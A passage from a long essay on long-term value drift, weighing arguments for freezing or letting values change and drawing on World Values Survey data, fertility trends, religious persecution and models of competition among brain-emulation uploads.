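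People can reject that conclusion by arguing that small differences in values are not ruinous, that people would come to agree after reflection, or that nobody will be able to optimise the universe so hard. But each of these answers also makes gradual drift less alarming. Drift could still be harmful, because after fifty generations people's values could differ much more than those of any two neighbours do today. But someone who trusts a neighbour and fears a distant descendant needs to say how much difference is too much, and nobody in this debate has a way to measure that.

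Carlsmith expects that a great many people would do far better with the universe than a machine that wanted only paperclips. He suggests that the danger has less to do with exact values than with the balance of power. People with different aims can live together partly because checks and balances stop any one of them from becoming a dictator. But a balance of power is not enough, because a world shared among machines that want staples and machines that want thumbtacks would still contain nothing of value. Carlsmith concludes that those who hold good values need enough power to protect them, but don't need to rule.

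This complicates the case for a singleton. Small errors in values would matter more under a singleton that pursued a single goal as hard as it could than they do in a divided world. The problem would be smaller if the singleton only enforced a few background conditions, as Bostrom allows.

A reader of the essay added an argument from population growth. Every birth adds someone whose values differ somewhat from those of people already alive, and reduces each existing person's share of power. Yet the reader doubted that he would be better off on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of 8 billion. The example shows that losing relative influence need not make anyone's life worse. It is a weaker reply to Bostrom's fear, because new people mostly trade with their neighbours and want similar things. The reader granted that newcomers who were warlike or who united against everyone else could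 be a disaster.

### Drift after a solution for AI

Values changed in every generation before AI systems existed, and species changed long before there were people. Much of the worry about values concerns AI systems that do not share ours. Selection would continue among machines too, so even if researchers built a first generation with exactly the right values, that would not guarantee that the hundredth generation had them.

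Some people conclude that solving the problem for AI would delay an alien future but not prevent it. Safe machines could greatly benefit people now alive without securing the distant future for their values, just as a doctor can save a ninety-year-old patient without giving the patient another fifty years.

An obvious reply is that whoever controls powerful machines could use them to stop the drift. *AGI and Lock-in*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that institutions built on artificial general intelligence could store a set of values without losing any detail and pursue it faithfully. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could continue for millions of years. This is a claim about feasibility, and the report hardly discusses whether people would want it. If the report is right, the drift generally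 seen in history so far could be stopped, though by an arrangement that looks very much like a singleton.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and risks of AI, would give AI systems some control of the future even if their values differ from his. He wrote in 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread he opened in 2020, that he would do the same for human children, who may not share his exact values either. He expects such systems to be conscious and to share many human concepts because they learn from human writing, and he sees no impartial reason to rank human values above theirs. In the same thread, he also doubted that any event would ever fix values permanently.

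This is the most thorough rejection of the word "unacceptable", but whether it holds depends on who the successors are. Parents can expect their children to inherit a human nature and most of a culture, but nobody knows whether AI systems would be conscious. Barnett's reasons would not apply to the society of Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers, because no one would be left whose preferences were worth satisfying.

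### Whether people would converge on good values

Value drift would be much less worrying if people who kept thinking tended to reach the same good values wherever they started. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to hold the right moral view and be moved to act on it. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so being nearly right could still mean losing much of it.

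People with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, which is one reason for hope. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks a good life means getting what one wants will both try to cure diseases. Once technology has dealt with disease and poverty, the first may want to turn people into beings in constant bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would regard as a disaster.

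People also have practical reasons to agree. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the American government put heavy pressure on the Church to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Many countries abolished the slave trade and slavery because Britain pressed them to, so even abolition, the change that looks most like moral learning, spread partly through power.

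People also haven't done much moral reflection yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who set off from one place in different directions. After ten metres the walkers must still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may not be. Two who walk in straight lines only one degree apart are separated by about 17 centimetres after ten metres and about 1.7 miles after a hundred miles.

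Past moral progress is the other main reason for hope. Over a few centuries, prevailing views on slavery, democracy and the status of women have improved, and much of the world has moved in the same direction. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this but doubt that it will continue by itself. They offer three possible explanations for it, none of which would continue to lead people toward the truth. The changes may have depended on which countries happened to become powerful. Modern values might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had begun in China, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values may instead have spread because they suit industrial economies, in which case they could lose their advantage when human labour no longer matters. Or countries may have become more alike because agreement makes trade easier and war less likely.

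Some changes for the worse have also attracted less notice. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, would also regret the shift to small families. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility had never fallen below four children per woman. Hanson regrets the same shift because he judges norms by whether they help a culture last.

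The way people won past reforms gives another reason for caution. Enslaved people, workers and women could protest, strike and argue for themselves, but chickens, people who do not yet exist, and digital minds designed to enjoy being servants cannot.

Better advice might not be enough to close these gaps. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that advanced AI could reason about ethics better than any human, but they doubt that most people would follow its advice. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their aims rather than whether those aims are wrong. Someone who suspected that years of moral reflection would persuade him not to buy his partner a birthday present would probably buy it anyway. With greater wealth, people might spend more on others once they had met their own needs, but the evidence for this is thin so far. Billionaires give away about $50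 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument does not depend on any of these examples. If there is an objective moral truth, it may be so strange that people who learned it would not want to live by it. People who found that their moral beliefs compelled them to act might avoid learning it. If there is no such truth, people start from different intuitions and follow different rules about which arguments to accept, and nothing ensures that they will reach the same conclusions. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences was best.

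The argument counts strongly against the idea that people's values will converge closely enough to make the future almost as good as it could be. But that test is very demanding, since a future might miss nine-tenths of the possible value and still be far better than the present. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be, and has since raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent. Much of his hope rests on trade between people who still disagree.

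He and Moorhouse also take seriously the possibility that something about the world leads very different minds to the same values. The arguments for the right view might be much better, or people might be able to tell from having an experience that it is good. They think this is more likely than a convergence among humans that excludes aliens and machines. If very different minds do converge, drift might eventually correct itself, provided that nobody fixed the wrong values in place first.

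### The risks of freezing values and of letting them run

Freezing present values would be safe if they were already right, and letting them change would be safe if reflection reliably led people to good values. MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to doubt that either condition holds. If the leading powers of 1800 had been able to found an institution of the kind that *AGI and Lock-in* describes, they might have preserved slavery for millions of years, sincerely believing that they were protecting civilisation from value drift. An institution founded today could likewise preserve factory farming, or some wrong that hardly anyone has noticed.

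Values left to drift could also become permanently fixed, without anyone intending it. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an evolutionary future could come about even if nearly everyone shared the same moral view. They add that some ideas may both spread easily and discourage further change, so that people who adopt them cannot later give them up.

A society could try to avoid both dangers by protecting only the means of correcting its values, such as free argument and the ability to reverse its decisions. It would still have to decide which changes count as corrections. The Mormons who gave up polygamy did so under government pressure, and most of their descendants believe the Church was right to change.

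## What is known about changing values, and whether the change can be reversed

Whether a society can correct its values later depends partly on how they change when nobody steers them. They might drift with no tendency to return, drift and then return, or keep moving in one direction. Value surveys, interviews that follow the same people for several years, and birth records all provide evidence about which is happening, although the longest international value surveys cover less than two generations.

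### Three patterns of change

Suppose a single number describes a society's values, and it changes by a random step of typical size 1 in every period. If nothing undoes the steps, the number follows a random walk, and its typical distance from the start (the standard deviation) is 10 after 100 steps.

If something pulls the values back towards a centre, so that the society keeps only 90 per cent of its displacement from one period to the next, the typical distance settles near 2.3. This is the earlier model of a shared norm under selection, with *s* equal to 0.1. Under a steady trend, which adds the same amount in the same direction each period, the distance grows in proportion to time.

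| Steps | Random walk | Pull towards a centre, 90% kept | Steady trend of 0.1 a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 2.3 | 100 |

The patterns are hard to tell apart after five steps but completely different after a thousand. If the trend is combined with chance steps of size 1, those steps obscure it at first, and its total effect only matches their typical total effect at the hundredth step. A society also has just one history, so observers see a single distance, which may be unusually large or small, and can't tell from it what the typical distance would be.

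A pull towards a centre can also be slow. If a society keeps 90 per cent of its distance from the centre in each 25-year generation, it takes about 165 years to close half the gap. A society could therefore be on its way back while seeming, to everyone alive, to have moved away permanently. The centre may also move. If values follow technology and wealth, as Garfinkel suggests, they could stay close to the centre and still change greatly as it moves.

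### Four decades of surveys

The World Values Survey, which questions national samples of adults, began in 1981 and completed its seventh round about forty years later. Seventy-six countries, with 406,185 respondents between them, have taken part at least twice, and every round included the same 40 questions about values. Respondents say, for example, how justifiable they find divorce, or whether obedience is an important quality in a child.

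Researchers can test whether countries are becoming more alike by measuring how widely countries' average answers to a question spread. The spread tended to grow over time on 27 of the 40 questions. Across all the questions, the median correlation between the date and the spread was 0.28, a modest effect. The change was much larger on questions that set individual freedom against obedience to the group. Between the first round and the last, the spread grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 per cent on euthanasia, and 42 per cent on obedience in children.

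Some countries moved in opposite directions. Between the first and most recent rounds of the survey in each country, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

Growing wealth cannot be the whole explanation, because values have changed differently in places where incomes grew at similar rates. Income per head roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong in the two decades after 2000. Over that time, average acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong.

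The divergence in values between countries has slowed. In 33 countries that supplied data in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s, values moved apart between the first two decades, with no significant change after that. Values would separate at a slowing pace if they followed independent random walks from a common start, or if they were under a weak pull, so the slowdown fits either explanation. But neighbouring countries became more alike, which independent random walks would not cause. The strength of the link between geographic closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 to 0.35. Shared religion also predicts shared values. Countries in the same region seem to be responding to one another or to a common history.

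This counts against Hanson's claim that the world's cultures have nearly merged into one. He could answer that the survey covers ordinary adults rather than the elites he has in mind, and that the trend he describes spans centuries. He could also answer that birth rates have fallen in both Pakistan and Australia, so countries can disagree more about divorce and obedience while moving in the same direction on the norms that worry him most. The survey is stronger evidence against a general monoculture than against his argument about family size.

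*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) draws on a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 unwritten rules for appropriate behaviour in ordinary situations. It reports that these rules have loosened. This is compatible with the divergence on moral questions, because norms can loosen on average while countries move further apart.

Four decades of survey answers are weak evidence of how values change over centuries. The scale stops at 1, so Canada's average of 0.74 must level off soon, whatever happens to Canadian attitudes. The questions asked in every round had to be written by 1981, so they leave out any moral issue that people noticed later. And if values change in steps as long as a generation, the survey covers fewer than two steps, which is too few even for the first row of the table.

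### Whether people change or generations replace them

A country's average values can shift because adults change their minds or because young people with different views replace the old. The cause affects how quickly a shift could be reversed, since adults can change their minds within months, while one generation takes most of a lifetime to replace another.

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) compared the two explanations on 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, using panels from the American General Social Survey for 2006 to 2014 in which the same people answered three times. If someone has really changed her mind, her third answer should resemble her second more than her first. If she has a settled outlook and her answers vary a little from day to day, her first answer should predict her third about as well as her second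 does. The test therefore shows whether each person's answers follow a random walk or keep returning to a centre.

The results were mixed but fit the idea that people's outlooks are settled somewhat better. The evidence for this is stronger across more than 500 questions from the same survey's panels, where most answers seem to reflect dispositions that people formed before adulthood. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* reports that sociologists generally agree that adults sometimes change a great deal, but that most of their values and attitudes rarely change permanently.

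These panels are short, however, and three interviews over a few years will catch few people in the middle of a major life transition. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that this agreement conflicts with growing evidence from longer panels, in which people's values change after such transitions. It uses data from six long-running panels to develop a model that allows for both early imprinting and later change.

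Some changes in national averages are also too fast for generational replacement alone to explain. Suppose Canadian adults are evenly spread between the ages of 18 and 78. In twenty years, a third of them die and younger people take their places. If the surviving adults' answers stayed the same, raising the national average on homosexuality by 0.25 would require the newcomers to score 0.75 higher than the people they replaced, which is three-quarters of the whole scale. Migration may account for some of the rise, but many Canadians probably changed their minds.

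For slower changes, the panel evidence suggests that a society that regretted its values could not quickly recover the old ones by persuading adults. It would have to raise its children differently and wait. But the same evidence gives some hope of reversal, because each new generation forms its outlook partly afresh, and parents and schools can pass on a change only if they keep teaching it.

### Births below replacement

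Birth records go back much further than value surveys and measure what people do instead of what they tell an interviewer. World fertility has fallen from about 5 births per woman in 1950 to a little above 2. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put it at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990, and gives 2.23 for 2026. Fernández-Villaverde and the economist Patrick Norrick argued in 2026 that the 2.23 figure was too high because it did not fully reflect recent falls in countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they estimate that the 2026 figure is at most 2.19. They put replacement level, the rate at which a population eventually stops growing or shrinking, at about 2.20 worldwide.

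Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick acknowledge that the difference of 0.01 is well within the margin of error, but the year of the crossing matters less than the direction. They fitted a statistical model to 236 countries and territories from 1950 to 2023 and found fertility trending downward in 219 of them, with none levelling off. Fertility in 2025 was 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.35 in Iran, so very low birth rates are no longer confined to rich countries.

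The world's population will keep growing for a while because the large generations of past decades are still having children and older people are living longer. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect it to peak at around nine billion in about 2056 if current trends continue. The United Nations puts the peak at 10.29 billion in 2084 in its main projection, but it has repeatedly lowered its forecasts. Its projection for 2100 fell from 11.21 billion in the 2015 edition to 10.18 billion in the 2024 edition.

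People may want as many children as ever and find it harder to have them, so falling fertility alone doesn't show that they value children less. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* argues that short-term changes in income or prices cannot explain the decline, and attributes it to "a broad reordering of adult priorities" in which parenthood matters less. But it attributes those new priorities to changing economic opportunities as well as changing norms, so its explanation still includes constraints. In Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the blogger responds to Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick by suggesting birth control as an explanation, which he thinks took longer to become truly available than simple accounts imply.

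The way fertility decline spreads is better evidence that norms have changed. *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026) finds that, among countries with similar incomes, a country is more likely to begin its decline if geographically and culturally close countries have already begun theirs. Later declines have also been much faster than earlier ones. People seem to learn about small families from their neighbours, which fits Hanson's view that norms of family size are shared and hard to change alone.

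People haven't yet begun to copy large families, though they might one day if they can copy small ones. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) find no case in which cohort birth rates have rebounded after falling low. Cohort rates count how many children the women born in a given year have over their lives. The more familiar annual figures can fall when women postpone having children and recover when they catch up, without changing final family size. Government schemes to encourage births can raise the annual figures a good deal while hardly changing how many children women end up having.

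If fertility recovers, the size at which the population eventually stabilises will depend on when the recovery begins, as Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) show in *Long-term population projections*. At 1.8 births per woman, with replacement at 2.1, each generation is about 86 per cent as large as the one before, and the population halves in about 4.5 generations. At 1.3 births, it halves in about a generation and a half. If fertility then returned exactly to replacement, the population would stay at its new size. Spears and colleagues calculate that, without a recovery, four-fifths of all the births there will ever be have already happened.

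### Whether inheritance will bring births back

Some researchers expect natural selection to reverse the decline in fertility. People from large families make up more of the next generation than people from small ones, and if they tend to have large families too, average fertility should rise. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, Collins and Page (2018) added this effect to the United Nations' forecasting method.

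The United Nations assumed that once a country's fertility had fallen, it would vary around a long-term average. In its equation, the gap between a country's fertility and that average shrinks by a fixed proportion in each five-year period, apart from chance changes. This is the pattern of a pull towards a centre. Collins and Page replaced it with an equation that biologists use for any heritable trait under selection:

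change in average fertility per generation = *h*² × (*θ* − *f*)

Here *f* is the average number of children per woman, and *θ* is the average number of children in the family that a child comes from. *θ* is larger than *f* because large families contribute more children to the average. If one woman has one child and another has three, *f* is 2 and *θ* is 2.5. The heritability *h*² is the share of the variation in fertility that comes from genetic differences. Estimates for modern populations tend to fall between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page used 0.3.

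They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for counts of random events. In that distribution, *θ* is always one more than *f*. Fertility in the equation therefore rises without limit, by 0.3 children per woman in every generation, instead of being pulled towards a centre. Collins and Page projected world fertility of 2.21 at the end of this century, compared with 1.82 under the United Nations' assumption, and a population of 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion.

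Such a trend is unlikely to continue forever, because selection normally uses up the genetic variation it works on and heritability depends heavily on circumstances. Among Danish twins, genetic differences explained almost none of the variation in women's fertility before birth rates began to fall, but as much as 40 to 50 per cent during the fall. Culture can also change fertility much faster than selection can. A rise of 0.3 children per thirty-year generation is 0.01 a year, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the average country has been losing about 0.062 births per woman a year. Fertility can't keep falling at that rate, since it can't go below zero, but the decline could more than cancel the effect of selection for a long time. Collins and Page accept that cultural changes could make the rise faster or slower than they describe.

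The tendency to have large families also has to be inherited strongly enough for the population to grow. Suppose each woman in a group with large families has 1.2 daughters, and 80 per cent of them go on to have large families too. That leaves an average of only 0.96 daughters per woman who stay in the group. Suppose also that women outside the group have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of those join it. The total population still falls by a little over 1 per cent per generation in the long run, even though daughters clearly take after their mothers. If 85 per cent of the group's daughters stayed, the population would eventually grow by about 4 per cent per generation. Evidence that large families run in families therefore doesn't show by itself whether the population will eventually grow.

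Even groups with many children have been having fewer. In 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, women born in the late 1980s had fewer children by the age of 30 than women born in the early 1950s. In India, fertility fell in all 16 groups of women that researchers defined by region, religion, education, and urban or rural residence. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but the average completed family shrank by about 20 per cent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

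The groups that interest Hanson are much more exceptional. If the Amish and the Haredim really double every twenty years, they grow by a factor of about 2.4 in a 25-year generation, even after some of their children leave. They could lose half of that growth and still pass the test comfortably. Little can be learned about such small and insular communities from averages for whole countries or for religious Americans. It is uncertain whether these communities would keep their habits as they became a large part of the population.

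Hanson set out both sides in *How Long Will Population Fall?* on Overcoming Bias. In a reply there, one of the two researchers who made the heritability forecast defended a more modest claim, that inheritance acts against the decline. He agreed that it is fair to ask whether this will raise fertility above replacement. The evidence supports his modest claim, but it does not justify confidence that selection will restore population growth soon, or that it never will.

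### What "irreversible" could mean

People who call a change irreversible may mean that it will last unless somebody acts to undo it, that people could undo it but would never accept the sacrifices required, or that nobody could undo it by any means.

On the evidence so far, low fertility seems to be irreversible in the weakest of these senses, since no country's cohort rate has recovered after falling low. People could still reverse it, because most couples could have more children if they wanted to. No one knows whether a government could bring about a recovery at an acceptable cost. Existing schemes have not done so, but few countries have spent as much on them as they spend on pensions or defence.

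Two episodes of religious persecution show how differently attempts to remove a set of values can end. In England in the 1550s, Mary I had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. Within a few years, Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass, and she later executed scores of Catholics. Mary's restoration of Catholicism failed largely because she reigned for only five years, and many Protestants survived her, in England or in exile, and could take office again. Most people's beliefs can hardly have changed as fast as the law did. The reversal mainly moved influence from one group to another, which is the kind of change described by the first sum in the notation for value drift.

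The Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France whom the Church regarded as heretics, did not recover from the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched against them in 1209. It lasted twenty years and killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Some record of their beliefs survives, so someone could revive their teaching today. But no living community was left to pass it on, and nearly seven centuries later no major movement has taken the sect's place.

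Whether the old values returned seems to have depended largely on whether people who still held them survived. This is encouraging for most modern value change, which leaves minorities who live by older norms, as the Amish do, but less so for a future in which one set of values removes all the others. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and how we read the English one depends on whose values we take as the reference. For English Catholics, Elizabeth's settlement was a lasting loss, because the national church never returned to Rome.

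### Why future changes might last longer

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that the constant change of past centuries is a poor guide to the future. He asks whether events could have effects that might easily have turned out otherwise, last for a meaningful part of civilisation's whole existence, and predictably make the future better or worse. History contains few clear examples, but constant change could still give way to a lasting outcome, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot.

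MacAskill thinks the forces that have driven historical change could stop. Rulers and believers have always died, they could not determine exactly what their successors would value, and they could not rely on any institution to pursue their goals afterwards. Advanced AI and biology might remove all three limits. People might live indefinitely, choose the preferences of their children and of the machines they build, or alter their own minds so that no argument could change a favoured belief. New inventions, which have upset many established powers, would also become rarer if society had discovered nearly everything it could.

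The panel studies strengthen this argument. If most adults' values stay settled and societies change largely because young people replace old ones, then ending death would remove one of the main sources of moral change. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die and others with better views succeed them, and suggests that moral progress may work the same way.

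Long life alone would not keep a person's values fixed. Suppose her values at the end of each year correlate at 0.99 with her values at the beginning, and the small changes add up. After fifty years, the correlation with her original values would be about 0.61, which might look like a fairly stable character. After five hundred years, it would be below 0.01. No panel study has lasted long enough to distinguish completely settled values from values that change this slowly. MacAskill's case is stronger for people who deliberately fix their values than for people who simply go on living.

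He also describes how a short period of control could become permanent, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who were secure for ten years might use the time to secure the next twenty, and then use those to secure the next forty. Whether this works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one, the leaders have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. If it stays at 10 per cent, their chance of lasting twenty periods is only 12 per cent, and they will eventually lose power.

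MacAskill has good evidence that people would try this, because rulers have often tried to destroy rival beliefs and make their own power permanent. His evidence that they would succeed is mostly about technology that doesn't exist yet. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be, and he expects most of that reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. His figure is a personal judgement about lasting effects of every kind, so it does not imply that the present course of values is already fixed.

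### Engineered changes in human nature

Human culture varies a great deal, but all societies share a genetic inheritance that changes very slowly. People everywhere tend to love their children, resent cheats and seek the respect of others. If this inheritance limits how far cultures can stray, it may pull values back towards a centre, unlike in a random walk. Some people who worry about the long-term effects of AI fear that advanced technology would let people alter this inheritance. Parents might begin by removing cruelty or the tendency to dehumanise enemies, which many would welcome. Their descendants would inherit the altered genes as reliably as unaltered ones, so nothing in their biology would tend to restore the old human nature.

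On this view, machines that faithfully served human wishes would not prevent the drift. They would help each generation become what it wanted to be, and each would want something slightly different from the last. Most people might approve of each change after careful thought, yet the result could be a society whose values hardly overlap with ours and which we would reject even if we fully understood it. The machines would also influence what people wanted, so the machines and people's wishes would keep changing in response to each other.

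Values can vary in many ways, which makes them less likely to drift back to their present state by chance. A random walk along a line is certain to return to its starting point, although the wait may be very long. The mathematician George Pólya showed in 1921 that return is not certain in three dimensions, where a walk on a regular grid has about a 34 per cent chance of returning. The people who fear engineered drift guess, from the amount of information in the human genome and in books, that human values have about a billion dimensions. The chance of returning would then be about one in two billion. But people today could be content with a society that did not share every detail of their values, and far fewer dimensions may matter to them.

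Critics doubt that capable machines would let present values disappear. A machine that understood these values and foresaw their loss might cure diseases, prevent anyone from building a dangerous successor, and then switch itself off. Critics also object that much apparent drift is only people correcting mistakes about the world, as when they came to accept lending at interest. If most change is of this kind, it should slow as people run out of mistakes to correct.

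A machine that protected today's basic values would have to overrule later people who sincerely wanted to change them, which would again risk making a moral error permanent. The other objection assumes that people have basic values beneath their mistakes, and that these values stay the same as people learn. Genetic changes and direct alterations of the brain could alter basic values without correcting any belief.

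Engineered change would be easier to undo than the destruction of the Cathars, provided that people kept good records. A laboratory that could rewrite a genome could presumably restore the old version, but the altered people might not want it back. MacAskill imagines a dictator who doesn't need to watch for rebellion because the subjects were designed to be loyal. He expects the power to alter oneself to be clearest in digital people, whose beliefs and preferences would be stored as data. An upload could save a copy of itself before each change and consult it later, but this would help only if the altered version cared what the copy thought.

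## Whether uploads would be worse placed than present humans to agree on restraint

An upload that kept copies of its earlier selves would still have to live among others that were less careful. It might fall behind them if it refused to copy itself without limit or to make untested changes to its own mind. Uploads might all prefer that everyone hold back, but they would have to agree on limits and then keep to them, which present humans often fail to do. Uploads might do worse than humans because they would multiply so quickly, about as well because they would start out as people, or better because they could inspect one another and bind themselves in ways that people cannot.

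According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), researchers have mapped the complete wiring of more than one adult fruit fly's brain, but have not yet recorded every impulse from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have connected a model of a fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, it had not released that part of its work.

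### Less time to negotiate

Because a copied upload needs no childhood, Bostrom thinks that a population of uploads might double in days or less.

Suppose one group of uploads doubles every 30 days and another every 60, and the faster group starts with 1 per cent of the population. Every 60 days, the faster group doubles twice and the slower group once, so the ratio of the faster group to the slower one doubles. That ratio has to rise 99-fold for the groups to be equal in size, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or 398 days. Two human groups that doubled every 25 and every 50 years would need about 330 years for the same change.

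Thirteen months is very little time for diplomacy. Governments negotiated the present law of the sea from 1973 to 1982, and many then took years to ratify it. If uploads took as long to reach an agreement, the faster-growing group would outnumber the slower one long before anybody signed.

The example assumes enough computers for everyone. Over the 398 days, the two groups together grow 196-fold, and no industry today could expand the supply of computers at that rate. But uploads would design and run the factories. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, cites economic models in which an upload economy doubles every few weeks or less. If the supply of computers grew more slowly than the two groups, uploads would have to compete for them.

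### Wages that only pay for a computer

Hanson worked out what this competition would do to wages, and Shulman builds on his account. Suppose a skilled upload can earn 100 a day, and the computer it runs on costs 10 a day to rent. Each new copy brings in a profit of 90 a day, so someone will make more copies. The extra workers push wages down and computer rents up until a copy earns no more than it costs to run. Uploads who depend on wages then live at subsistence, earning just enough to pay for hardware and a network connection.

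A state could not easily rescue uploads with a guaranteed income. Bostrom points out that if uploads could reproduce freely, the scheme would soon go bankrupt, even in an economy growing extraordinarily fast. A single claimant who doubled every month would become 4,096 claimants within a year.

Low wages also make an agreement harder to keep. Someone with money to spare who keeps a promise while a rival breaks it may lose some income. But an upload that needs all its earnings to rent the computer it runs on can no longer afford to run if it gives up 5 per cent of its working time for music. A rival lineage that is 5 per cent more productive can outbid it for the computer. Each upload might support a rule that protected leisure for all, but would risk its existence by following the rule alone.

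This pressure would be much weaker for uploads who owned their computers, because they would not have to outbid others for hardware to run on. How likely uploads are to agree on restraint therefore depends partly on who owns the hardware when copying begins.

Bostrom's point that a protective country falls behind its rivals would also apply to uploads, and the country would fall behind much sooner. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One regulates copying and its economy doubles every four weeks, while the other does not and its economy doubles every three. After a year, the second economy is about 20 times larger.

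### Who would become an upload first

The first uploads would probably not be typical people. Mapping a brain in enough detail currently destroys it, so the volunteers would have to be dead, dying or willing to take an enormous risk. Any healthy volunteers would be unusually tolerant of risk, and others would then copy their minds. A group of such people may be quicker to try dangerous changes and slower to accept limits on them.

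Cost would narrow the choice further. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, down from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first complete map of a worm's nervous system. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so even at $100 each the bill would exceed $8 trillion. The price would have to fall much further before anyone tried, and even then only governments and very large companies might be able to afford the first scans. Copying a finished scan would cost almost nothing by comparison, so a few early choices could decide whose character most of the population had.

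Selection would continue after the first scans. Suppose a thousand ordinary people are uploaded, of whom 999 do not want to copy themselves and one is happy to do so without limit. If that one doubles every 30 days, its copies outnumber all the others after ten doublings, or 300 days. The population started as a fair sample of human values, but within a year most of its members have the values of one person.

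These effects could partly cancel out. Many uploading enthusiasts also worry about the safety of advanced AI, so some early volunteers might be unusually careful. Whoever paid for the scans could also test candidates and turn down the reckless ones. Another option would be to scan the brains of people who had arranged to be frozen after death, which would remove the need for healthy volunteers who enjoy danger. All this requires the people in charge to value caution more than being first.

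### Changing minds without understanding them

Uploads might also alter their minds long before anyone understood how values arise in a brain. Researchers could make small changes to many copies, test them, keep the one that performs best and repeat, much as breeders improved crops without knowing genetics. Shulman expects most of the altered copies to be impaired or mentally ill and a few to be more productive. Experimenters would have to delete the failures to free computers for the next attempt. People who found this horrifying would refuse to take part, which would leave the work to those it troubled least.

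The tests would measure ability and miss much of what people value about one another. Suppose experimenters make 1,000 altered copies and keep the one with the highest score, which will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If caution and test scores have a slight negative correlation of −0.2 among the copies, the winner will be about 0.65 standard deviations less cautious than the average copy. If each round produces as much variation as the last, the winner of the fifth round will be more than three standard deviations less cautious than the original person, without anyone having intended it. Even with no correlation, caution would change at random from one round to the next.

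Experimenters could slow this down by leaving long gaps between rounds, so that each improved mind had time to work out how to protect its values before the next change. They could also stop after a few rounds and use the intelligence gained for something safer. But both plans fail if anyone else with the technology continues, so they require the agreement that uploads might find hard to reach. Some people who worry about this would rather have a monopoly or a strict regulator control the technology from the start.

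Uneven improvement would also disrupt the rough equality of power that Millidge thinks cooperation needs. If some uploads became a hundred times more capable than others, the weaker ones would have little to offer in a negotiation and little power to punish the stronger ones for breaking an agreement.

### Problems that people already have

One reply to these arguments is that uploading would not create the problem. Uploads would begin with the values, memories and knowledge of the people they came from, and could keep using the same laws and treaties. If present humans' values are already drifting and they cannot agree to stop it, uploads would inherit that failure.

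*Ems evolve* (2017) argues that fears of losing what we value through competition apply to almost any future with agents who are human in a broad sense, because biological evolution could produce the same result more slowly. People have also begun handing some of their mental work to machines without uploading. Someone may use satellite navigation today and let a machine write her blog tomorrow. If each step takes away a millionth of what she cares about and doubles the rest, she has good reason to take every step, but she may notice too late how little of her is left.

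Most farmers in history also lived close to subsistence and lost their land if they could not farm it profitably, yet they had music, festivals and friendships. Poverty alone did not eliminate these things, although Bostrom fears that more efficient rivals eventually would.

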